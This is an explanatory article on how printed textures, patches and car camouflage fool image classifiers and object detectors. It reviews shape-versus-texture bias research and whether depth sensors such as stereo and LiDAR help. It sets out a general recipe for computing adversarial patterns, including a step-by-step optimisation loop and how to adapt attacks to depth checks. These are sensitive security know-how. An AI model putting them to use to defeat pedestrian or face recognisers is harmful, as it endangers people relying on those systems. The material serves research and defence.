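# How texture and appearance fool object recognisers, and whether depth and other cues protect them

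## How recognisers use surface appearance and geometry

Object recognition programs name the things in an image and often mark where they are. Phones use them to check faces, cars to find pedestrians and road signs, and robots to pick out the parts they have to grasp. Most recognisers work from an ordinary camera, which records colour and brightness but not distance, so a zebra and a good life-size photograph of one can produce almost the same pixels. In spoofing, someone exploits gaps like this by presenting a surface, picture or object that makes a recogniser report something that is not there, miss something that is, or give something the wrong name.

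How much a distance sensor helps keep a recogniser from being fooled by surface appearance depends on how the recogniser reaches its answer and how finely the sensor can measure at the relevant distance.

### From pixels to labels and boxes

An image classifier scores an image against each name on a fixed list, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. One common design, the convolutional neural network, slides small grids of numbers called filters across the image and records how strongly each spot matches. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that filters in the early layers resemble edge detectors, while those in later layers look more like objects. A newer design, the vision transformer, cuts the image into square patches (196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels for a 224 by 224 image), turns each patch into a vector,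 and updates every vector with information from all the others.

Engineers train a classifier on labelled photographs, adjusting its weights to raise the probability it gives the correct label. The loss they reduce is the negative logarithm of that probability, and it has no term for distance or volume. By this measure, "zebra" is a correct label for a photograph of a zebra poster. The error occurs when another system treats the label as evidence that a real zebra is there.

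An object detector returns a list, and each entry holds a rectangle (the "box"), a class name and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Designs differ in how they find candidates:

- Faster R-CNN places nine template boxes of various sizes and proportions at each position, scores each for "objectness" (any object at all, as against background), and sends the best few hundred to a second stage that names them and adjusts their edges.
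- YOLO does everything in one pass. Its original version divided the image into a 7 by 7 grid, and each cell predicted two boxes and one set of class probabilities.
- Transformer detectors predict a whole set of boxes directly. During training, as the background chapter of *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) explains, an algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one prediction.

The losses for all of these reward the correct label, the right confidence and a correctly placed rectangle in the image plane. A cardboard cut-out that fills the same rectangle as a person would give the same loss as the person.

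Training therefore allows recognisers to use three-dimensional form but does not require it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains that training to tell classes apart selects any feature that is sufficient to separate them in the dataset. If stripes separate zebras from every other class, a classifier can rely on stripes. One classifier in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) labelled a person in zebra-pattern clothes "zebra" with high confidence, and a horse "zebra" with low confidence. Blending the horse picture with the zebra cloth raised the confidence. These are single illustrative pictures, and the same work found shortcuts based on shape as well as texture, so a preference for texture is common but not universal. *Inference Dynamics* (November 2026) still lists texture, background and co-occurring objects among the regularities that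 classifiers frequently exploit.

Neural networks can represent solid form when their training target requires it. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, showed people and networks three pictures, two of one object from different angles and one of a different object, and asked for the odd one out. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100% is perfect, DINOv2, a network trained on images alone, scored 28.5%. VGGT, which contains DINOv2 as its first stage but was trained to predict depth and camera position across several views of a scene, scored 83.0%. People scored 78.9%, which was not significantly different from VGGT's score. The gap between the networks is large, though part of it may come from the test itself, since the researchers read DINOv2's answer from the similarity of its features and VGGT's from its confidence in its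 own depth estimates. VGGT also still works from pixels, so it has learned to infer shape from appearance very well but does not measure shape directly.

### Which cues measure distance

An appearance cue is information from the colours and patterns in an image. Texture here means a repeated fine pattern on a surface, as opposed to an object's outline or the arrangement of its parts. A geometric cue is measured information about distance or three-dimensional shape.

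| Cue | What the sensor records | Does it measure distance? |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | Pixel colours | No |
| Colour | Pixel colours | No |
| Outline | Pixel colours on either side of an edge | No; it gives a flat silhouette |
| Monocular depth | One ordinary image | No; a network infers distance from appearance |
| Disparity | Two images from cameras a known distance apart | Yes, once software has matched the images |
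| Motion parallax | Successive images from a moving camera | Yes, but only up to an unknown overall scale |
| Infrared | Infrared brightness | Not by itself; it can show differences in material or temperature |
| LiDAR | Travel time of reflected laser light | Yes, directly |

Monocular depth is the method most likely to mislead a newcomer because its depth maps look just like those from a depth sensor. But it estimates every value from image cues such as shading, perspective and familiar sizes, so a picture that fools the eye can fool it too.

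Disparity and motion parallax depend on both geometry and appearance. The geometry is exact, but it needs corresponding points in two images. *DoubleStar* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2021) notes that algorithms find these points by matching similar features, such as shapes and colours, and that a wrong match gives a false depth. With a single moving camera, a large object far away and a small one nearby can also project to identical images, so the scale has to come from another source, such as a motion sensor.

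Depth cameras can also use infrared light to measure distance. Some project a pattern of infrared dots onto the scene to give the matching algorithm features to match. Others measure how long the light takes to return.

Geometric sensors can fail without an attack, and each type fails under different conditions. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, lists textureless, repetitive and hidden regions as problems for plain stereo; strong ambient light and transparent or shiny surfaces for stereo with a projector; and weakly reflecting surfaces, stray reflections and bad weather for LiDAR.

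### Depth from disparity, and how fast it degrades

Disparity is the shift, in pixels, of the same point between the left and right images of a stereo pair. Finding the corresponding points is called stereo matching, and the rest is school geometry. A camera with focal length f (in pixels) places a point at sideways position X and distance Z at image coordinate fX/Z. Now put an identical camera a distance B to the right, pointing the same way. Seen from there the point has sideways position X − B, so its image coordinate is f(X − B)/Z. The disparity d is the difference:

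d = fX/Z − f(X − B)/Z = fB/Z, and so Z = fB/d.

The sideways position cancels out. B is the baseline. The derivation assumes parallel cameras, so a slight rotation of one of them after calibration shifts d and makes the calculated distances wrong.

Since d sits in the denominator, far objects have small disparities and a given matching error costs more there. Differentiating Z = fB/d and substituting back gives

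depth error ≈ (Z² / fB) × disparity error.

The error in measured depth grows with the square of the distance. In *Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras*, Keselman, Woodfill and colleagues (2017) measured 2.1 mm of noise at 1 m and 8.0 mm at 2 m on a small commercial depth camera, an increase of about four times.

For a stereo camera pair with focal length f = 1000 pixels and baseline B = 0.12 m, fB = 120. At 2 m the disparity is 60 pixels, and a one-pixel error changes the depth estimate by 4/120 m, about 3 cm. At 20 m the disparity is 6 pixels, and the same error changes the estimate by 400/120 m, about 3.3 m.

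When a face is in front of this pair of cameras, with the nose at 0.5 m and the ears 10 cm further back, the nose has a disparity of 240 pixels and the ears 200, a difference of 40 pixels. A flat photograph facing the cameras has the same disparity everywhere. Tilting it produces a smooth ramp and bending it produces a curve, but neither reproduces the shape of a nose. Stereo can therefore easily tell a face from its photograph at this range.

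For a pedestrian 30 cm deep standing 20 m away, the front of the body has a disparity of 6.00 pixels and the back 5.91, a difference of about 0.09 pixels. The measurable difference is smaller because the cameras can't see the person's back. Keselman and colleagues put the typical disparity error of a passive stereo camera at about 0.1 pixels, roughly the same as the difference across the pedestrian's whole depth.

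Better matching software may not solve this problem. In *Lite Any Stereo V2* (2026), the most accurate network compared, FoundationStereo, had an average disparity error of 0.14 pixels on ETH3D, a small set of laser-scanned scenes, and 0.86 pixels on KITTI 2015, a set of road scenes. The KITTI error is nearly ten times the pedestrian's relief, though it is an average over whole images. Software could reduce random noise by averaging over the many pixels on a body. But matching compares neighbourhoods of pixels, so neighbouring errors tend to go in the same direction, and averaging helps less than the pixel count suggests.

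With better optics (f = 2000 pixels and B = 0.5 m), the pedestrian's relief rises to about 0.7 pixels. But Gammelli and colleagues note that when the cameras are farther apart, a point is more often visible from one and hidden from the other.

At 20 m the modest stereo pair can still show whether a figure stands clear of its background. A person at 20 m has a disparity of 6.0 pixels and a wall at 25 m has 4.8, so a person standing 5 m in front of the wall differs by 1.2 pixels from one painted on it. A free-standing cut-out at 20 m is harder to tell from a person because it also stands clear of its background.

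LiDAR avoids the quadratic penalty because it times a laser pulse to the surface and back instead of triangulating. The range is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light. A 30 cm difference in range changes the return time by 2 nanoseconds, whether the surface is 5 m or 50 m away. However, the returns get weaker with distance, and the beams spread apart until only a few strike a distant person.

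### What a spoof aims at, and where extra cues enter

Each of the three goals of spoofing requires a different change to a detector's output. To create an object, an attacker raises the confidence of a box where no such object exists. To hide a real object, the attacker lowers the scores of every box on it below the reporting threshold. To rename an object, the attacker changes its class without changing the box.

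How much geometry helps depends on the attacker's goal. If a poster makes a recogniser report a pedestrian, a distance sensor can show that there is only a flat wall. If a pattern hides a car, the sensor still detects a large solid object in the lane, although the system may not be able to identify it. Depth is less consistently useful when an attack changes an object's label. It could in principle distinguish a turtle from a rifle by shape, but it gives little help with a stop sign and a speed-limit sign, which are both thin plates on posts.

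A designer can add extra cues through fusion or through a consistency check. Fusion merges the cues inside one model, which produces a single answer. *Hardening RGB-D Object Recognition Systems against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Zheng, Demetrio and colleagues, 2023) studies a typical fusion system that uses colour and depth (RGB-D). One network processes the colour image, and a twin network processes the depth map after software has converted it into an image of surface directions. The system joins the two sets of features layer by layer, condenses them and passes the result to one classifier. That classifier is trained on labels, as a colour-only one is, so if colour is enough to get the labels right, nothing in training forces the classifier to rely much on depth.

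A consistency check compares the readings from separate cues and raises an alarm when they conflict. For example, a camera detector might report a pedestrian where LiDAR detects nothing nearer than the wall. Fusion can hide this kind of disagreement. But someone has to decide how much disagreement should trigger the alarm, sensors disagree fairly often even without an attack, and the alarm alone does not identify which cue is wrong. Zheng and colleagues propose a different defence, which rejects an input whose fused features lie too far from the average for the predicted class. This tests whether the input is unusual, not whether colour and depth agree.

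### How to compute an adversarial texture

The simplest spoof is a photograph shown in place of the real object. An adversarial texture is a printed pattern computed to mislead a network. It is called a patch if it covers part of a surface and a camouflage if it covers all of it. The pattern is computed much as a network is trained, except that the network's weights stay fixed and the pattern changes.

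Early patterns of this kind tended to stop working when the camera moved, because the attacker had computed them for one exact image. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this with a method they called expectation over transformation. "Expectation" is the mathematical word for an average. The attacker looks for the pattern x that minimises

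average over t of [ −log P(target label | t(x)) + λ × distance(t(x), t(x₀)) ]

Here t is a random transformation that turns the pattern into a camera image: it picks a viewpoint, a distance (and so a scale), a lighting level and some camera noise, and for a solid object it renders the pattern onto the object's surface. The first term is small when the network gives the attacker's chosen label a high probability. The second keeps the result looking like the original pattern x₀, and λ sets how much that matters. In practice the attacker repeats a loop:

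1. Draw a batch of random transformations (Athalye and colleagues used 40 at a time for solid objects).
2. Render the current pattern under each one and run the network on the resulting images.
3. Compute the average loss, and trace back through the network and the renderer how each colour in the pattern affects it.
4. Change the colours slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and keep them within the valid range.

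No single view dominates the average, so the resulting pattern works from most views. Covering a wider range of views generally requires a more visible change to the pattern.

Researchers 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern computed to make a classifier label it "rifle", and photographed it 100 times from many angles. Inception-v3, a standard classifier of the time, labelled it "rifle" in 82% of the photographs, "turtle" in 2%, and something else in 16%. It labelled a baseball with a pattern computed to read as "espresso" as "espresso" in 59% of photographs, "baseball" in 10%, and something else in 31%. It labelled both objects correctly every time when they had ordinary colouring. The attackers had full access to the network's internals, and the network is now old, so these percentages do not carry over to current systems. The pattern did not change the turtle's shape, so a distance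 sensor would still have measured the shape of a turtle.

The attacker can use the same loop for the other goals by changing the loss. To hide an object from a detector, the attacker minimises the detector's confidence in the boxes around the object. For a patch, t also varies the patch's position and angle on the image.

### How researchers score attacks and defences

Attack success rate is the share of trials in which the spoof causes the error its maker wanted. It depends heavily on which errors count. For the printed turtle, the rate is 82% if the recogniser must call it a rifle and 98% if any wrong label counts. The rate also depends on which distances and angles the experimenters included.

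The standard score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 (or 0 to 100%). A detection counts as correct if it has the right class and its box overlaps the true box by enough, with overlap measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. Precision is the share of reported detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall for one class, and mAP is the mean over classes. On COCO, a widely used set of everyday photographs, the score also averages over ten overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95. This makes it strict, and the best real-time detector in *GTR* (2026) reached 59.4%. A hiding attack lowers mAP, but an attack on one kind of object may hardly change it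 because mAP averages over all classes.

A system that raises alarms needs a different measure, and researchers often use AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of spoofs caught against the share of genuine cases wrongly flagged. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen spoof gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen genuine case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When spoofs are rare, an alarm with a high AUC can still be useless. If a check catches 95% of spoofs and wrongly flags 1% of genuine cases, and one case in 10,000 is a spoof, it will raise about a hundred false alarms for each spoof it catches. Face systems have their own error rates, which measure missed spoofs and false alarms separately.

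All of these numbers depend on whether the attack was adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the defence. Against a check that compares a camera detector with monocular depth, an adaptive attacker adds a term to the averaged loss so that the same printed pattern also produces a plausible depth map. This does not work against LiDAR, because printed colours barely affect the timing of a laser pulse, so the attacker has to build a solid shape or interfere with the light. Testing a defence against an attacker who ignores it therefore gives only a lower bound on the success rate that a better-informed attacker could reach.

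## Test images that pair one object's shape with another's texture

A classifier that can identify zebras by their stripes doesn't need to learn their outline. To test how much networks rely on texture, researchers make images that combine one object's outline with another's texture, and record which object the network names. The best-known result, from 2018, is that networks go by texture and people go by outline. Later studies dispute how much of this difference comes from the networks and how much from the images and the scoring.

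In this research, "shape" means the contours in a flat image, both an object's outline and the lines inside it. Like texture, it is an appearance cue that a printer can reproduce.

### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested the common belief that convolutional networks (CNNs) recognise things by assembling edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. They first removed cues from the images. Four networks trained on ImageNet, about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, did about as well as people on colour and greyscale photographs but much worse on black silhouettes and line drawings. That fits a dependence on texture, but the gap could also arise because the networks had seen no drawings in training, and networks often fail on unfamiliar kinds of image.

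So the researchers made images that keep both cues and set them against each other:

1. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 classes (cat, elephant, bottle, clock, truck and so on), and 48 pictures of textures, three per class. An animal's texture was a patch of its skin or fur. A man-made object's texture was often many copies side by side, such as a mass of bottles.
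2. They kept only pictures that all four networks named correctly.
3. They merged pairs by neural style transfer, an algorithm that adjusts an image until its layout matches one picture and its fine statistics match another, with both measured inside a trained network. This produced 1,280 cue-conflict images.
4. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had a second and a half to click one of 16 icons. Their instructions favoured neither cue. The networks received the same images, and the researchers translated their 1,000 labels into the 16 classes.

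The score is the shape bias:

shape bias = S / (S + T)

S is the number of images that the person or network labelled with the shape's category, and T is the number labelled with the texture's category. Answers that match neither category are excluded.

People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. Given an image of a cat with an elephant's skin, ResNet-50 assigned 64% probability to "Indian elephant", and its next most probable labels were a lemur and a swan.

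Two further experiments encouraged the interpretation that networks recognise objects by texture. The first used BagNets, which are designed to use only small image patches and cannot relate distant parts of an object. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, against 93% for a full ResNet-50, so local detail is evidently enough to classify much of ImageNet. In the second, Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that surface texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the repainted images. Its shape bias was 81%. The architecture could therefore learn to use shape, and the bias towards texture came from the training photographs.

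The paper also argued that shape bias makes networks better. Training on ordinary and repainted images together lowered the error on a standard set of 15 image corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, from 76.7 to 69.3. As the base of a Faster R-CNN detector, the best network, trained on both kinds of image and then fine-tuned on ordinary ones, raised mAP on a standard photograph set from 70.7% to 75.1%. But the network with the 81% shape bias, trained on repainted images alone, reached only 70.6%, so the detection gain did not simply follow the shape-bias score.

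### What the ratio hides

Because shape bias is a ratio, it doesn't measure how often a network recognises either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network naming the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score, 0.8, as one naming them in 80% and 20%, though the first network can barely use either cue. A network's shape bias can therefore rise without any improvement in its use of shape, if its use of texture declines faster.

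In 80 of the 1,280 images, the shape and the texture come from the same class, which leaves 1,200 with a real conflict. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, ran six networks on these 1,200 images, and each network gave between 669 and 877 answers that matched either the shape or the texture. The ratio therefore excludes 27% to 44% of their answers.

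Restricting the answers to preselected classes also changes the shape-bias score. If a network's best guess for an image with a cat's shape is "rabbit", which is not on the list, and its second guess is "cat", the scoring uses "cat" and counts the shape as recognised. Kim and colleagues scored the same ImageNet-trained CNNs on the same images with and without the restriction. With it, the networks named the shape in 20% of images and the texture in 30%. Without it, they named the shape in 4% and the texture in 21%. The shape bias computed from those averages is 40% with the restriction and 16% without it.

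Geirhos and colleagues warned in a footnote that many of the test images looked hard to recognise. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in a sample of them, people got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. A keyboard filled with elephant skin, for instance, no longer looks like a keyboard. People will rarely answer with a texture they cannot identify, so part of the human score of 95.9% may reflect illegible textures rather than a preference for shape.

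Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the icons people clicked were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. They also note that style transfer spreads the texture over the background, so the texture fills the frame while the shape occupies only part of it. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested the effect of that background by masking it. With no change to the networks themselves, masking raised the shape-bias scores of ordinary networks by about as much as training on repainted images had raised them on the standard test.

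Kim and colleagues built a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, which drops the conflict altogether. It has 6,000 images in 20 classes, ten that people recognise mainly by shape (clock, hourglass) and ten that they recognise mainly by surface (strawberry, cheetah, brain coral). A shape image shows only an object's contours, in white on black. A texture image consists of shuffled patches cut from inside the object. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. The score looks at where the correct label falls in the network's full ranking of labels:

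sensitivity = average of 1 / (rank of the correct label)

A correct label scores 1 if the network ranks it first, 0.5 if second and 0.01 if hundredth. Each network gets separate sensitivities for shape and texture, and the ratio between them is then calculated.

A standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 on this benchmark, almost an even balance between shape and texture, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Among 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture, so greater use of one did not always mean less use of the other.

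A weakness of the replacement is that its shape images and texture images show different classes, so a network counts as preferring shape if it does better on outlines of hourglasses than on patches of strawberry. When the researchers included classes with less distinctive cues, the results became mixed and statistically insignificant. They also judged the benchmark partly by whether it matched their expectations about each training method, so that agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

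### Removing one cue at a time

Cue-conflict images test which cue a network prefers when two disagree, but not how much it relies on each cue to recognise an ordinary picture. Burgert and colleagues measured reliance by damaging one cue at a time and recording how much accuracy remained.

They used 800 ImageNet photographs in the same 16 classes. They cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt overall shape. They used a 6 by 6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, to disrupt local shape, meaning the contours of individual parts. They removed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, which showed written class names instead of icons and included a "not clear" button. The table gives accuracy on damaged images as a percentage of accuracy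 on intact ones.

| | Overall shape shuffled | Local shape shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, newer training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (newer CNN) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| MobileNetV3 (small CNN for phones) | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
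| CLIP ViT (trained on images with captions) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet50 keeps 80% of its accuracy with little texture but only 28% when local shape is removed. This suggests that its weakness is a dependence on local shape, which better training reduces considerably in the same architecture. Some of that improvement may come from familiarity with the test's distortions, since Burgert and colleagues concede that newer training recipes often damage images in ways that resemble tile shuffling.

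The finding that networks rely on contours in everyday photographs may not carry over to other kinds of images, such as aerial views of farmland. When the researchers trained the same architecture on satellite and aerial images, smoothing the texture substantially hurt performance, and on medical images colour mattered more.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, objected that the columns of such a table are not comparable. A large drop can mean that the network relied heavily on a cue, or that the shuffling destroyed far more information than the smoothing did. They proposed a common scale of damage, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), and built it without using any of the networks under test:

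1. Describe every intact image with hand-designed filters that record detail at several scales and positions.
2. Find the directions in that description that best separate the 16 classes.
3. Compute J, the spread between the class averages divided by the spread of images within each class. A high J means that the classes are easy to tell apart.
4. Repeat the measurement on the damaged images, in the same space, and compute SDI = 1 − J(damaged) / J(intact).

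An SDI of 0 means the damage left the classes as separable as before. Jiang and colleagues then blurred images to suppress texture and warped them on a grid to suppress shape, at many strengths, and compared accuracy where the two kinds of damage had similar SDI. All five CNNs lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. They concluded that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues had found.

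In both the July 2026 study and the earlier one, vision transformers generally held up better than CNNs, and removing colour did the least harm to every network except one in the earlier study. The two studies reached opposite answers on shape against texture, but calibration may not be the reason, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the ways of damaging the images. At representative settings, before any matching, four of their five CNNs already lost more accuracy to blur than to warping (ResNet50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under warping). Warping bends contours but leaves them continuous, while tile shuffling cuts them and adds false edges at every seam. Blur also weakens edges, reducing an image's edge structure to about 66% of the original in Burgert and colleagues' measurements, while the bilateral filter kept 80%. Some of what Jiang and colleagues count as reliance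 on texture could therefore be reliance on sharp contours. They say that their conclusions depend on the chosen operators, models, dataset and reference features.

Part of the dispute is about how to separate texture from shape. The 2018 texture pictures included masses of bottles, each with its own outline. The same fragment can count as texture in one study and as local shape in another. The studies agree more closely that older CNNs depend heavily on small-scale detail of one kind or the other, and that newer training reduces this dependence. The distinction hardly matters to someone who wants to fool a recogniser with a printed sheet, because a sheet can carry fur, stripes and the outline of an eye equally well.

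### Models that answer in words

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in text. Most join an image network to a large language model, so their answers can depend on the question's wording as well as the picture. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave the cue-conflict images to a range of these models and asked each to choose one of the 16 classes. Shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%, compared with 22% for ResNet-50 and 96% for people. When the researchers asked for a short caption instead, nearly all scores fell in the same range. CLIP, the image network in most of these models, scores about 60% by itself.

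Changing the wording of the prompt changed the scores, within limits. An automated search for prompts moved one model's score as low as 49% and as high as 72%, and prompts that asked for texture usually worked better than prompts that asked for shape. The language half of the system also turned mixed evidence into one-sided answers. In the three models that Gavrikov and colleagues examined closely, the probability of the shape or texture option was nearly all or nothing, although the output of the image half contained information about both. The model's confidence therefore gives little sign that a picture's shape and texture conflict.

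Instructions do not easily change people's responses either. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to name the texture and ignore the shape, participants still named the shape about 70% of the time, perhaps partly because many of the textures are unrecognisable.

The models in that study include GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which are now several generations old, so the exact figures are out of date. Other evidence also indicates that training with language pushes models towards shape. CLIP comes closest to people, of the networks Burgert and colleagues tested, when shape or texture is damaged. Kim and colleagues found a significant shape preference in all the OpenCLIP networks they tested, but also in DINOv2, which learns from images without captions. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift towards shape when language guides the training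 of an image classifier.

### Does reliance on shape protect against adversarial textures?

*PatchAttack* (2020), which fools classifiers by pasting small textured patches onto images, describes a shape-biased network as the best potential defence against these patches. In principle, a classifier that ignores texture should not be fooled by a false one.

The most favourable evidence that shape bias and resistance to altered pictures rise together seems to come from adversarial training. Each step of this training searches for the small change to a picture that most increases the network's error, then trains the network to label the altered picture correctly. Chen and colleagues compared three CNN architectures trained this way with their ordinary counterparts. The adversarially trained networks chose shape about 67% of the time on cue-conflict images, against 25% for the ordinary ones. For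 ResNet-50, accuracy on deliberately altered pictures rose from 0.35% to 36%, but accuracy on clean ones fell from 76% to 58%.

Although shape preference and resistance to small pixel changes appeared together, several results suggest that neither caused the other. Chen and colleagues found that adversarial training made the networks' early filters smoother, which blocked fine noise. Most hidden units became detectors of simple colours and patterns, specialised for neither shape nor texture. The smoothing alone could explain the resistance to small pixel changes.

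The rise in shape bias after adversarial training may be partly a product of the ratio used to measure it. On REFINED-BIAS, Kim and colleagues found that adversarial training had no significant effect on shape preference and did not increase sensitivity to either shape or texture. But the rise is probably not all artefact. When Chen and colleagues tested silhouettes, which have no texture, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 22% correctly, compared with 4% for the ordinary one.

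In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) tested 14 people and 76 networks on pictures covered with noise of one coarseness at a time, from broad blotches to fine grain. They recorded how strong the noise had to be to reduce accuracy to 50%. The range of coarseness that does harm is the observer's "channel". People's channel is about one octave wide (an octave is a doubling of fineness). The networks' channels were between 2.3 and 6 octaves wide, so noise too coarse or too fine to disturb people still disturbed the networks.

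Across all the networks, those with narrower channels tended to have a higher shape bias. Among ResNet-50s given increasing amounts of adversarial training, those with wider channels tended to resist attack better. These opposite relationships are hard to reconcile with the idea that shape bias and robustness have a common cause. They do not contradict Chen and colleagues, since a network can gain shape bias from adversarial training and still have a wide channel. Adversarial training also moved the networks further from human vision in channel width. The link with shape bias is a correlation across networks that differ in many other ways.

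Other attempts to settle the matter point in several directions:

- *Small changes computed for each image.* *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) reports that a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary and repainted ImageNet together resisted these better than one trained on ordinary images alone.
- *One small pattern added to every image.* The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) cites work in which shape-biased networks were as vulnerable as texture-biased ones.
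- *Noise, blur and weather.* *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) describes an experiment that raised shape bias by suppressing texture in the training set, and found no clear causal link with robustness. Burgert and colleagues cite *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) for the possibility that repainting helps by itself, whatever it does to shape bias.
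- *Training on contours.* Tripathi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *Robustifying Deep Vision Models Through Shape Sensitization*, laid one picture's edges over another picture's shuffled tiles and trained networks to name the edges. ResNet50's corruption error fell from 75.0 to 58.5, yet its accuracy on cue-conflict images rose only from 18% to 21%. The networks also improved on naturally confusing photographs, which no attacker had designed.

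Repainting and contour training seem to be sensible ways to prepare a network for fog and noise. There is little evidence that they protect against an adversary, and that evidence concerns faint changes spread over a whole image. A printed patch is a different problem because it makes a strong, visible change to one part of the image. *PatchAttack* fooled a network that was then the leading defence against faint changes, at least when any wrong label counted as a success.

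A more general reason for doubt is that the attacker's loop from the previous section follows whatever the network responds to. If the network responds to contours, the loop will draw contours. A network that ignores texture leaves the attacker fewer features to use, but the attacker can still print the others.

### How close the tests come to a real spoof

Most spoofs leave the true object in place and add a false cue, so cue-conflict images, despite their faults, model spoofing better than damaged images do. They test which cue a recogniser prefers when one is misleading. Damaged images test how much it relies on a cue, which matters when fog or distance removes that cue.

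*Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) tested networks on images that put a familiar texture on a shape they had not learned. A ResNet-50 classified images by texture 55% of the time when it had learned the shape and 70% of the time when it had not. A vision transformer's rate also rose by about 15 percentage points. A network built to penalise reliance on texture lowered the rate on learned shapes to 30%, but it identified the shape correctly in only 30% of images. The rise on unfamiliar shapes is a practical concern for robots and cars, which often meet objects outside their training classes and may classify them by their surface texture.

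These percentages are not attack success rates, because the textures come from real elephants and clocks, and nobody searched for the ones that would do the most harm. A network could score perfectly on every cue-conflict image and still be fooled by a computed pattern like the one on the 3D-printed turtle. The tests also require the network to choose among known classes for one large object in the middle of a digital picture, so they cannot measure the attack that matters most for a pedestrian detector, a pattern that stops it from detecting a person.

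The test images also exclude ordinary photographs. In a photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both indicate a cat, so shape bias, however strong, would not change a classifier's answer.

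## Printed patches and camouflage that mislead object detectors

A printed pattern can stop a detector from reporting a person or a car in plain view. The attacker computes the pattern by averaging over many simulated views, as with the 3D-printed turtle, but aims to hide the object instead of changing its label. Since 2019, researchers have moved these patterns from flat boards to clothing and to the whole painted surface of a car, mainly to make them work from more directions.

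### From a hand-held board to clothing

In 2019 Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé printed a patch that a person could hold in front of the body to evade a person detector. A patch on a rigid board is easy to simulate because it stays flat, so its image is only shifted, scaled or tilted. But it is awkward to carry, and it is hidden from the camera when the person turns sideways.

A T-shirt is easier to carry, but its folds distort the pattern. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how T-shirt designers simulated folds with thin-plate splines, which bend an image smoothly so that chosen points land in new positions. Later work used 3D models to compute clothing textures that look like ordinary fabric.

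To hide a person, a patch also has to defeat more than one part of the detector. Many detectors propose dozens of overlapping boxes for each person, then keep the most confident one and delete those that overlap it heavily, a step called non-maximum suppression. Yan and colleagues argue that if a patch attacks only the confidence scores, the other parts of the detector can compensate. Their patch also pushes the boxes off the person and interferes with the deletion step. Detectors that learn to make exactly one prediction per object usually skip non-maximum suppression, so interfering with it has little effect on them.

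### Camouflage computed on a 3D model

A 40 cm patch turned 60° away from the camera looks 20 cm wide, and at 90° it vanishes. It also looks smaller from farther away. At a focal length of 1000 pixels, a patch facing the camera is 80 pixels wide at 5 m and 20 pixels wide at 20 m. Paint that covers a whole car is less affected by both angle and distance. As one door turns away, the bonnet or the boot turns towards the camera, and the side of a 4.5 m car still spans 225 pixels at 20 m.

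Each part of the paint moves differently as the camera circles the car, so the attacker can't compute such a pattern on a flat picture and instead renders it onto a 3D model, as with the turtle. In 2018 one group trained a neural network to imitate the renderer, and another later used a genetic algorithm to search for patterns by trial and error. Most later work has used differentiable renderers, which let the attacker adjust the colours step by step, as with the turtle. A 2022 method called FCA covered the whole car, partly so that the pattern would still work when the car was far away or half hidden.

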